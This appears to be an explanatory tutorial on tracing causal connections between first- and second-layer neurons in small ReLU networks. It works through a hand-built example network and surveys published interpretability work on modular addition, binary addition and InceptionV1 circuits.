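# How to trace which first-layer neurons drive which second-layer neurons in a small neural network

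## The network, its neurons and what counts as a causal connection

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Its units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Training normally sets the weights and biases, so nobody decides in advance what each neuron will respond to. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find this out afterwards. In a small MLP, they can work neuron by neuron, establishing what each first-layer neuron responds to and then following its signal to the second-layer neurons that use it.

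For a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) the whole computation fits in three lines:

```
h1 = ReLU(W1 x + b1)
h2 = ReLU(W2 h1 + b2)
y  = W3 h2 + b3
```

Here x is the list of inputs, h1 and h2 hold the values of the neurons in the first and second hidden layers, and y is the output. Each W is a table of weights, with one row for each neuron in its layer and one column for each number the layer receives, and each b is a list of biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number that goes into ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, and the number that comes out is its activation. The distinction matters because pre-activations of −0.1 and −20 both give an activation of 0, although the first neuron is much closer to firing.

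A sensor neuron is a first-layer neuron whose activity marks some property of the input. An aggregating neuron, or aggregator, is a second-layer neuron that combines the signals of several sensors. Both names are descriptive and are unlikely to appear as technical terms in the research literature. A consumer is any later unit that takes a given neuron's output as input. A published term for this is "client neuron", which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use in *Zoom In* for a neuron in a later layer that relies on a particular earlier one.

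### An example network with known wiring

The network below has four inputs, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1. The inputs form two pairs, (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the network's task is to compute whether the members of each pair differ.

```
Sensors       s1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
              s2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
              s3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)
              s4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)
              s5 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 - 4)

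Aggregators   a1 = ReLU(s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 + 5·s5 - 1)
              a2 = ReLU(s1 + s2 + s3 + s4)

Outputs       y_and = a1          (both pairs differ)
              y_or  = a2 - a1     (at least one pair differs)
```

The first sensor is active when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and the second in the opposite case, so their sum is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. This depends on ReLU. Without it, the sum would always be (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1), which is zero, and would not show whether the inputs differ. Sensors s3 and s4 treat the second pair in the same way. The pre-activation of s5 is 0 when all four inputs are 1 and negative otherwise, so s5 is never active on binary inputs, although its connection to a1 has the largest weight in the network.

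On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs differ, the computation runs as follows.

| Unit | Weighted sum plus bias | Pre-activation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 − 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 0 − 1 | −1 | 0 |
| s3 | 1 − 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s4 | 0 − 1 | −1 | 0 |
| s5 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 4 | −2 | 0 |
| a1 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 5·0 − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 | 2 |
| y_and | 1 | no ReLU | 1 |
| y_or | 2 − 1 | no ReLU | 1 |

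The other fifteen inputs need no separate tables, because everything after the first layer depends only on how many pairs differ.

| Pairs that differ | Inputs of this kind | a1 | a2 | y_and | y_or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In effect, a2 counts the differing pairs, and a1, with its bias of −1, stays at zero until the count reaches two. The output y_or has to subtract a1 because a2 alone would give 2 when both pairs differ. So a1 feeds two units, with opposite signs, and a2 feeds one.

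Hand-built networks of this sort are common in theoretical work because their makers know the right answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the same pair of difference neurons in a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. A third neuron adds the numbers, and half the total of all three neurons is the maximum. They also hand-set the weights of a bigger network, which takes two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Such networks are easier to analyse than trained ones. For a network of the same shape that learned this task by training, they note that the weights give no insight into whether it runs the same algorithm.

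### What a circuit is

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections said to produce a given behaviour, but published definitions differ on whether it must actually do so. In the glossary of Olah and colleagues, a circuit is just a subgraph of the network, with neurons (or weighted combinations of neurons) as its nodes and the weights between adjacent layers as its edges. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the smallest such subgraph responsible for a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the parts only as "hypothesized to drive" the behaviour, and lets the user choose whether a node is a neuron or something larger. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word operationally for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and acknowledges that the result depends on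 how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the match.

The example network shows why some such qualification is hard to avoid. A natural circuit for y_and consists of s1 to s4, a1 and the connections that run through them. It can leave out s5 on binary inputs, because s5 is always 0 there. But on the input (2, 2, 2, 2), the values within each pair are equal and s5 takes the value 4, which drives a1 to 19. The circuit therefore accounts for the behaviour perfectly on binary inputs but badly on some others. Proposing a circuit means making a claim, which can be wrong, about a behaviour on stated inputs.

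### Setting a value by hand

The claim that s1 drives a1 is also causal, because it is about what would happen to a1 if s1 were set to a different value and the rest of the network computed as usual. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on testing networks against proposed algorithms, formally defines an intervention as replacing the chosen variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. On the earlier input (1, 0, 1, 0), s1 does drive a1. If we fix s1 at 0, the inputs and the other four sensors keep their values, but the pre-activation of a1 drops from 1 to 0, a1 falls silent, and y_and changes from 1 to 0.

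*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) has a similar case. A tiny network for a true-or-false task receives the input (0, 1). Its first hidden neuron takes the value −0.34, and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Fixing that one neuron at 1.34 raises the output to 0.48. Any output above zero counts as "true", so the prediction changes to "true".

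McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Hydra Effect* that we can speak of causes inside a neural network because its computational graph is a causal graph. The inputs are the outside conditions, every later value follows from them by a fixed function, and a change made by hand spreads forward along the edges. They work with large language models but say that the framework applies to deterministic feedforward networks in general, which include MLPs. The causal facts are about the network itself, and they do not claim that networks learn causal models of their training data. These facts are unusually easy to establish because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, we can measure and manipulate the small parts of a network with perfect precision, which is not possible with the weather, a brain or an economy.

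The same paper gives an exact criterion for a direct causal connection. A variable Y is a parent of a variable X if there is some setting of all the other variables at which some change in the value of Y changes X. The connection is direct because the other variables are held fixed. Input x1 affects a1 on many inputs, but only through the sensors. With the sensors fixed, x1 has no effect on a1, so it is not a parent of a1.

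The criterion requires only one suitable setting, so an intervention that changes nothing on one input does not refute a connection. On (1, 0, 0, 0), for instance, only one pair differs and a1 is already silent, so fixing s1 at 0 leaves a1 unchanged. The criterion also makes s5 a parent of a1, because fixing s5 at 1 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0) raises a1 from 0 to 4, although no binary input can produce that value of s5. By this standard the example network has nine direct connections from sensors to aggregators: s1 to s4 each feed both a1 and a2, and s5 feeds only a1. Whether a connection exists and whether it affects the result on the inputs of interest are separate questions. Anyone who confuses them will either include s5 in the circuit for no reason or deny a connection that exists.

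### Why correlation is not enough

Two neurons can rise and fall together without either one driving the other. Running the network on many inputs and looking for correlated neurons is therefore an unreliable way to find connections, though it takes less work. In the example network, the correlation between a1 and a2 is 0.82 over the sixteen binary inputs, each counted once. These neurons are in the same layer and neither feeds the other, but they are correlated because they share the sensors s1 to s4. The correlation between s1 and a1 is only 0.33, even though s1 feeds a1.

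The recordings are more misleading than the figure of 0.82 suggests. On every binary input, a1 equals ReLU(a2 − 1), which is what a neuron would compute if it took a2 as input with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. More recordings from binary inputs could not distinguish this imaginary wiring from the real one, but a single intervention can. When a2 is fixed at 0 on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), a1 would fall to 0 if it took a2 as input. Instead, a1 stays at 1, and y_or is the only output that changes.

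The equations show that two neurons in the same layer have no connection, but mistaking correlation for causal influence is a more serious risk between layers. In a trained MLP hardly any weight is exactly zero, so almost every first-layer neuron has some connection to almost every second-layer neuron, and a strong correlation is an easy but unreliable way to pick out the connections that matter. Correlation can also mislead about what a neuron detects. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a detector of dogs' bodies, which could correlate highly while being importantly different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accordingly classes methods that only find information encoded in a network's activations as "not mechanistic without causal intervention". These methods can still suggest where to intervene,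 and the survey values them for auditing and for locating signals.

### Neurons first, then weights

Researchers studied single neurons for years before anyone systematically studied the connections between them. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites work from the mid-2010s that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length in networks trained on text. In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights, and he and his colleagues described the resulting approach in *Zoom In* in March 2020. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and observed that each of its neurons is a weighted combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. If one understands the neurons on both sides of a connection, one should be able to understand the connection too. They reported cases where this worked, including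 a car detector built from window and wheel detectors.

The proposal depends on understanding the neurons before the weights, because a weight of 5 between two neurons of unknown function means almost nothing. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same research, Olah compares this to reading a program without knowing what its variables stand for. He reduces the task to correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them, two steps he calls "not at all easy". The first layer is the exception, because its weights connect directly to the inputs, whose meaning is already known. By his count, the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

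Those figures also show a limit of the approach, because some of the neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe how the field has since moved, largely for this reason, from single neurons to "features", which may be patterns spread over many neurons. Researchers still study single neurons, however. *Parasite Features* (2026) represents each neuron of a hidden layer as a separate node in a causal graph. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents a circuit for closing a quotation, in which two MLP neurons help turn separate signals for single and double quotation marks into one signal for any quotation mark and another for its type.

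For a small MLP, the proposal comes down to asking what each sensor detects, how the aggregators combine the sensors' signals, and how we know the answers are right. Olah put the last question to his audience as "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" One could be fooled by the formula a1 = ReLU(a2 − 1), which holds on all sixteen inputs but misdescribes the wiring.

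## Finding out what each first-layer neuron detects

The first hidden layer is the easiest to interpret because its weights apply directly to the inputs. In an image network, each weight of a first-layer neuron multiplies one colour value of one pixel, so we can draw the neuron's weights as a picture. Researchers often publish such pictures, but *Visualizing Weights* notes that they rarely look at the weights deeper in a network.

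### Templates and thresholds

Among inputs of equal length (the square root of the sum of their squared values), the one that points in the same direction as a first-layer neuron's weights gives the largest weighted sum. The weights are therefore a template for the input that excites the neuron most. Johnson (2019) uses the word "template" in lecture slides on linear classifiers, which compute the same weighted sum without a ReLU. The neuron is active only if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold equal to minus the bias.

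According to *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023), a first-layer neuron with weights W and bias b is active where its pre-activation, W·x + b, is positive and inactive everywhere else. The points where the pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the active side. Changing the bias moves the boundary without turning it. On the active side, the activation is proportional to the distance from the boundary.

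| Sensor | Weights on x1, x2, x3, x4 | Bias | Active side | Binary inputs that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | x1 > x2 | 4 of 16 |
| s2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | x2 > x1 | 4 of 16 |
| s3 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 | x3 > x4 | 4 of 16 |
| s4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0 | x4 > x3 | 4 of 16 |
| s5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −4 | total > 4 | none |

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that neurons in later layers have less simple boundaries, which can bend where they meet the boundary of an earlier neuron. In the example network, when s5 is inactive, a1 is active where |x1 − x2| + |x3 − x4| exceeds 1. If we plot x1 − x2 against x3 − x4, the boundary of a1 is a diamond with corners where x1 = x2 or x3 = x4, which is where the sensors switch on and off.

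Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012) published an early study of templates in trained MLPs, *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*. They trained networks to remove noise from small patches of photographs, and called the incoming weights of a first-layer unit its "feature detector". In a network with one hidden layer of 2,047 units, most feature detectors looked like small dots or like striped patches at various angles and scales. A third group looked like random noise, but only because the weights varied very little and rescaling each picture to full contrast exaggerated the variation. Burger and colleagues concluded that these units respond to the average brightness of a patch.

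### Proposing a label and testing it

To label a neuron, we plot its incoming weights in the same layout as the input, using the same scale for all neurons. We run the network on a dataset, record the neuron's pre-activation on every input, and list the inputs that give the highest and lowest values. We propose a label based on the plot and the lists, then use it to predict the neuron's activity on inputs we haven't looked at.

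Suppose we did not know the wiring of s1 and had only its recordings. It is active on four inputs, all of which have x1 = 1, so we might label it "x1 is on". But x1 is also on in four inputs that do not activate s1, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). To test a label, we therefore need to count both how many of the neuron's active inputs fit the label and how many of the inputs that fit the label activate the neuron. "x1 is on" gets four out of four on the first count and four out of eight on the second.

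Checking the low end of the list would have revealed the mistake. The lowest pre-activation of s1, −1, occurs when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, which suggests that x2 suppresses the neuron. The activations alone would not show this, because ReLU outputs 0 for all twelve inputs on which the neuron is inactive. The improved label, "x1 is on and x2 is off", is correct on all sixteen binary inputs.

Even so, a constructed input can show that the label is wrong. On (3, 2, 0, 0), s1 is still 1 even though x2 is well above zero. The label "how far x1 exceeds x2" holds on every input and matches the weights. Constructed inputs matter most when properties tend to occur together in the data. Burger and colleagues found that many of their first-layer units had strongly correlated activity on photographs but not on pure noise. An artificial patch may distinguish two labels that agree on almost every photograph.

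A neuron can also be labelled from its weights when recordings of its activity are uninformative. The recordings of s5 on binary inputs contain only zeros, but its weights and bias show that it responds to a total above 4. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) labelled first-layer neurons of the language model GPT-2 Small largely from their weights. An attention mechanism mixes information from the surrounding words before it reaches these neurons. Gibson approximated that step using a single sample text, then ranked word fragments by how much each would raise or lower a neuron's pre-activation. For one neuron, "favour", "colour" and "BBC" ranked near the top and "favor", "color" and "Texas" near the bottom, so Gibson labelled it as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. Some of the neurons Gibson found were never active on the sample text.

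A label of this kind describes what activates a neuron. It takes interventions to test whether the neuron affects later neurons in the way the label suggests.

### Wave detectors in modular addition

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, so 50 plus 60 is 13 modulo 97. Small MLPs can learn it, and their first-layer weights follow a pattern simple enough to write as a formula. Most of the networks described here have one hidden layer, so their first-layer neurons feed into output units, one for each possible answer. The network receives each of the two numbers, a and b, as a list with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. A neuron therefore has a separate weight for every value of a and every value of b, and its pre-activation is the sum of one weight for a, one weight for b, and the bias.

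If we plot a trained neuron's weights against the numbers they belong to, we typically see a wave. Apart from its height, the usual description is:

```
weight for input a      cos(2πka/p - φa)
weight for input b      cos(2πkb/p - φb)
weight to answer c      cos(2πkc/p - φa - φb)
```

Here p is the modulus, such as 97, and k is the frequency, the number of complete waves between 0 and p. The phases φa and φb set the positions of the peaks. All three waves have the same frequency, and the phase of the output wave is the sum of the two input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each of 512 trained neurons has a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) plots each neuron's output phase against the sum of its input phases, and the points lie close to the diagonal.

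The phases show that such a neuron is most active when a and b are both at peaks of their waves. The correct answer is then at a peak of the output wave, so the neuron adds most to the scores of a set of evenly spaced answers that includes the correct one. With p = 97 and k = 10, those peaks are 9.7 apart. One neuron cannot single out the correct answer, but neurons with other frequencies add most to other sets, and only the correct answer consistently gets a large contribution.

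If this account is right, a network of such neurons should work without any training. Swaroop (2026) tested this for p = 97 in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using a construction from earlier work by Gromov. Swaroop gave each neuron random phases and spread the frequencies evenly. The accuracy, averaged over 40 random draws, was as follows.

| Randomly generated ReLU neurons | Accuracy |
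|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% |
| 64 | 36.5% |
| 256 | 97.9% |
| 512 | 99.99% |

The construction needs so many neurons because each one is unreliable. Swaroop calculates that a neuron adds 0.135 on average to the score of the correct answer, with a standard deviation of about 0.48 (a variance of 0.232). As the number of neurons grows, their errors largely cancel, and Swaroop proves that accuracy approaches 100%.

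The check shows that neurons of this form can do the task, but trained neurons may have a different form. When Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons, the input weights were close to square waves, with most values near one of two levels. A square wave is easy to mistake for a cosine, because a cosine of the same frequency accounts for 81% of its variance. The rule for the phases still held almost exactly, and replacing all the weights of the trained networks with ideal cosines of the same frequencies and phases lowered the average accuracy only from 99.98% to 99.96%.

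Swaroop also made this kind of replacement in networks trained with 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Replacing the input weights with square waves and the output weights with cosines raised their accuracy on new inputs from 0.40% to 95.8%. Swaroop infers that training had largely encoded the correct method, though the networks could not yet use it. The result is also a warning for anyone testing labels, because a network with idealized weights can perform far better than the network it is meant to describe.

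Some neurons in these networks are hardly worth labelling. Swaroop found that a minority had no clear wave, and setting their outputs to zero changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) observed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, shrank most neurons towards zero while a few with a dominant frequency grew.

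*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found only simple single-frequency neurons in the first layer of MLPs with up to four hidden layers. Neurons in later layers could combine several of these signals, so the first-layer neurons act as sensors and the later ones as aggregators.

### Binary addition with a weighted sum

Primozic's *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network with two hidden layers, like the example network. It adds two 8-bit numbers, and sums above 255 wrap around. Its 16 inputs are the binary digits of the two numbers, with −1 standing for a binary 0. It has 12 neurons in the first layer, 10 in the second and 8 in the output layer, and only 422 weights and biases in total. Primozic expected to find logic gates passing carries from digit to digit, as in an electronic adder.

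The raw weights showed no clear pattern. Primozic then continued training, periodically rounding weights that were close to values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Afterwards, the weights in each first-layer neuron roughly doubled from one binary digit to the next, and matching digits of the two numbers had similar weights. A digital-to-analogue converter uses the same doubling to turn separate binary digits into a single voltage.

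A three-digit example shows why this adds the numbers. The weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, from the least to the most significant digit. The number 3 (binary 011) contributes 0.25 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.25, and the number 4 (binary 100) contributes −0.25 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.25, so the total is 0. The numbers 5 and 2 contribute 0.75 and −0.75, which also total 0. In general, the total is half the sum of the two numbers, minus 3.5, so the pre-activation depends only on that sum, and the neuron has added the numbers before it applies its nonlinear function.

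This layer uses Ameo, a nonlinear function that Primozic designed for logic tasks, instead of ReLU. According to *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, Ameo changes direction twice and crosses zero three times. A neuron with this function is therefore positive in separate strips between parallel hyperplanes, rather than on one side of a single hyperplane. As the sum of the two numbers increases, the neuron's output rises and falls like a sine wave. Three neurons that Primozic plotted had periods of 8, 4 and 32. Binary digits also alternate at regular intervals as you count up, so a single first-layer neuron supplies nearly everything needed to compute some output digits.

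The later layers mainly route these waves to the right outputs and combine them. They use tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens near −1 and 1, which makes the waves squarer and brings the outputs closer to the two target values. Primozic also reports that the later layers add waves of different periods to create a shifted wave that no first-layer neuron produces. The published example is weak evidence for this because it compares −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6) with sin(x/2 + π), which equals the first term alone.

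The converter label is also only approximate. In several neurons, the printed weights for the most significant digit involved have opposite signs for the two numbers, so only the smaller weights match. Primozic reports perfect accuracy on 32,385 input pairs and describes them as all possible combinations, but two 8-bit numbers can form 65,536 ordered pairs.

### Where labelling fails

Some neurons have no single label because they respond to several unrelated properties. If the example network had another sensor, ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − x4), it would output 2 on the input (1, 0, 1, 0) and 1 on (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). A label based only on its highest output, such as "the first member of each pair is on and the second is off", would cover just one of these five inputs. If the two pairs described unrelated things, an accurate label would have to mention both pairs.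 Unrelated properties often share a neuron when a network represents more signals than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Labels based only on the strongest activations can also fail for a neuron with a single, regular pattern. An ideal cosine neuron for modular addition reaches its maximum when both numbers are at peaks of the cosine. It is active on about half of all pairs, but only about 18% of pairs bring it above half its maximum. Someone who looked only at that 18% would miss nearly two thirds of the pairs that activate the neuron, so a fair test of a label uses inputs from the whole range of activation.

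In other cases, we can see a neuron's template clearly but can't describe what it detects. When Burger and colleagues added a second hidden layer to their denoising network, many first-layer templates looked noisy or showed features that were hard to interpret. In their experiments, networks with more hidden layers generally removed noise better.

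## Reading the weights between the first and second layers

Once we have labelled the sensors, the weights in W2 show how the aggregators use them. In the example network, W2 and the second-layer biases are as follows.

| Aggregator | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the weight matrix holds the weights into one second-layer neuron, and each column holds the weights out of one first-layer neuron. Because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, a positive weight can only excite the second-layer neuron, raising its pre-activation, and a negative weight can only inhibit it, lowering its pre-activation. The size of the weight is how much the pre-activation changes when the first-layer neuron's activation rises by 1. As in the first layer, each neuron's bias sets its threshold.

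### How the bias decides the gate

Suppose an aggregator receives n sensors, each either 0 or 1, all with the same positive weight w. When k of them are active, its pre-activation is wk + b, where b is the bias, so the aggregator is active if k is greater than −b/w. An aggregator that needs at least m active sensors must be silent when m − 1 are active and respond when m are. This gives the condition

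```
m - 1 ≤ -b/w < m
```

The aggregator is an OR gate if m is 1, an AND gate if m equals n, and an "at least m of n" gate for values in between. With four sensors of weight 1, a bias of 0 gives OR, −1 gives "at least two of four", −2 gives "at least three of four" and −3 gives AND. The aggregator is always active if the bias is positive and never active if it is −4 or lower.

On binary inputs s5 is always 0, so a1 and a2 each depend on four sensors of weight 1. The bias of a2 is 0, which makes it an OR gate. The bias of a1 is −1, so it is active when at least two of the four sensors are. To see that this means "both pairs differ", we need the first-layer weights as well as the row for a1. They show that s1 and s2 are never active together, since x1 cannot be both above and below x2, and the same holds for s3 and s4. So a1 is active when one of s1 and s2 is active and one of s3 and s4 is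 too.

A gate describes only whether the aggregator is active, and not how large a number its consumers receive.

Trained networks rarely have equal weights, and one set of unequal weights can produce quite different gates. For example, three sensors p, q and r might have weights 3, 1 and 1.

| Bias | The aggregator is active when |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | any of the three is active |
| −1.5 | p is active, or both q and r are |
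| −2.5 | p is active |
| −3.5 | p is active and so is q or r |
| −4.5 | all three are active |

With a bias of −2.5, q and r affect how strongly the aggregator responds but never whether it responds. We find the gate by listing the combinations of active sensors and comparing each total with the threshold. The list doubles with every extra sensor, reaching more than a million entries for 20 sensors.

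A negative weight adds a "not" condition. An aggregator ReLU(s1 − s3) would be active when s1 is active and s3 is not. ReLU(1 − s1 − s2 − s3 − s4) would be active only when both pairs match, because its bias keeps it on unless a sensor turns it off.

### When the size of a weight misleads

It is tempting to rank an aggregator's connections by the size of their weights. But in a ReLU network these sizes are partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of s1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10:

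```
new s1             = ReLU(10·x1 - 10·x2) = 10 · (old s1)
weight into a1     = 0.1
weight into a2     = 0.1
```

Suppose we multiply s1's incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Every aggregator and output keeps the same value on every input, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The row for a1 now reads 0.1, 1, 1, 1, 5, so s1 looks ten times weaker than s2 although its influence hasn't changed. The signs of the weights stay the same because c must be positive.

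We can correct for this by multiplying each weight by the sensor's typical activity, such as its average over the inputs of interest.

| Sensor | Weight into a1 | Average activity on binary inputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, original | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| s1, rescaled | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| s5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last line addresses the other way to misread this network. Ranking by size would put s5 at the top of the circuit, even though s5 plays no part in it on binary inputs.

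The standard deviation, which measures how much a sensor's activity varies, is sometimes a better measure of activity than the average. A sensor that always outputs 1 has a high average but a standard deviation of 0. It acts as a bias and carries no information about the input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a related case in a small trained network. One of its features responded mainly to line breaks, but the largest positive weights into that feature came from the position in the text. Position also reached the feature by another route, and the two signals added up to a roughly constant amount. Negative weights explained the feature's behaviour.

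Their model also has a case very similar to s5. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" makes it more likely to predict "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight worsens any prediction it affects. Turner and colleagues explain such weights as interference between signals that have to share the same limited space.

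Large weights can also be informative. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights in the same model pointed to sensible continuations and improved the model's predictions. To compare the two rankings across the whole model, Turner and colleagues deleted weights in order of size in one test and in order of their measured effect on the predictions in another. Deleting by effect harmed the predictions far less at every level of deletion. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised prediction error by only about 0.01 nats.

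There are usually too many small weights to inspect. *Visualizing Weights* recommends starting with the largest weights and notes that nobody knows how much the rest contribute. One way to reduce the problem is to train networks with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to read.

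### Multiplying the matrices

The weights in W2 describe an aggregator in terms of sensors. We may want to describe it in terms of the inputs instead, as we did for the sensors, and the obvious way is to multiply the matrices. The product W2W1 has one row for each aggregator and one column for each input. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results "expanded weights", and they would be exact if there were no ReLU between the layers. For the example network they are:

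| Aggregator | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −21 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are badly wrong. The template for a1 seems to favor inputs that are on, but it predicts a pre-activation of −1 even with all four on, so by this template a1 should never be active on binary inputs. The template for a2 predicts that the inputs have no effect on it. The 5s come entirely from s5, which is inactive on all binary inputs. The four sensors that actually drive a1 and a2 are missing from the templates because, without ReLU, s1 and s2 cancel, and so do s3 and s4. Weighting each sensor by how often it is active would remove the 5s but would not restore the other four sensors.

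This cancellation also occurs in trained networks. InceptionV1, the image classifier described earlier, has boundary detectors that respond where a finely patterned area meets a coarsely patterned one, whichever side the fine pattern is on. According to *Visualizing Weights*, neurons two layers earlier that respond to fine patterns strongly affect these detectors, exciting them in some contexts and inhibiting them in others. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the earlier neurons seem to have no influence.

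We can recover the correct template for an input by leaving out the sensors that are inactive on it. On (1, 0, 1, 0) only s1 and s3 are active, and the weights of a1 on the inputs become 1, −1, 1, −1 with a constant of −1. This gives the correct pre-activation of 1. On (0, 1, 1, 0) the active sensors are s2 and s3, and the weights are −1, 1, 1, −1. So a1 has a different input template for each set of active sensors, and each template is exact for the inputs that activate that set. The same approach leads to methods for measuring contributions on a single input.

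Multiplying in the other direction, W3W2, should give the effect of each sensor on the outputs.

| Output | s1 to s4, each | s5 |
|---|---|---|
| y_and | 1 | 5 |
| y_or | 0 | −5 |

The sensor s1 can affect y_or, although this table shows no effect. On (1, 0, 0, 0), s1 is the only active sensor and y_or is 1, and fixing s1 at 0 changes y_or to 0. The signal travels to y_or through a2 with a weight of 1 and through a1 with a weight of −1, but a1 is inactive on this input, so only the path through a2 contributes. On (1, 0, 1, 0), both aggregators are active and the two paths cancel, so fixing s1 at 0 leaves y_or at 1.

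The inputs to a2 and its incoming weights are all zero or positive, and its bias is 0, so its pre-activation is never negative. Its ReLU therefore never changes the value, and we could delete that ReLU and multiply the weights through a2 without error.

Expanded weights can also be informative when they are only approximate. *Visualizing Weights* describes an InceptionV1 neuron that combines many detectors of black-and-white areas. The expanded weights show that together these detectors respond to an absence of colour in the centre of the image region. In *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026), the task was to put a trained network's shuffled layers back in order. Multiplying two weight matrices, while ignoring the nonlinear function between them, helped to show whether they belonged to the same block. *Bilinear Decomposition* instead proposes changing the network. It argues that ReLUs are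 the main obstacle to understanding a model from its weights, and suggests replacing ReLU layers with bilinear layers, which multiply weighted sums together.

### Cars and curves in InceptionV1

The best-known attempts to read circuits from a trained network's weights concern InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same neuron at many positions in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid shows how the earlier neuron's signal at each position affects the later neuron.

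Olah and colleagues found a car detector in a middle layer called mixed4c. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The three neurons in the preceding layer with the largest weights into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, as Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) recount in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. The parts make sense together and their positions match the layout of a car, which would be hard to explain as coincidence, but neither fact measures how much the car neuron depends on these three inputs.

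Rajaram and colleagues tried to find the same circuit automatically. They ran the network on 100 photographs of cars and scored pairs of neurons by how active the earlier neuron was and how sensitive the later one was to it. The method found all three neurons. It also returned others that respond to cars, partly because the researchers had set it to select five neurons in each layer.

In their next experiment, weights were a poorer guide than they had been in the car circuit, where they led to the right neurons. The researchers retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two kinds of object, then tried to remove one kind by cutting the connections between selected neurons. Selecting the neurons with the largest weights had a negligible effect on accuracy, as did selecting neurons at random. Selecting them by the researchers' own score had a large effect.

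The case for the curve detectors is much stronger. These neurons, in an earlier layer, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. They receive input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that when a simple detector and a later one have similar orientations, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, so the later neuron is excited by a matching piece of curve at each point. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's orientation.

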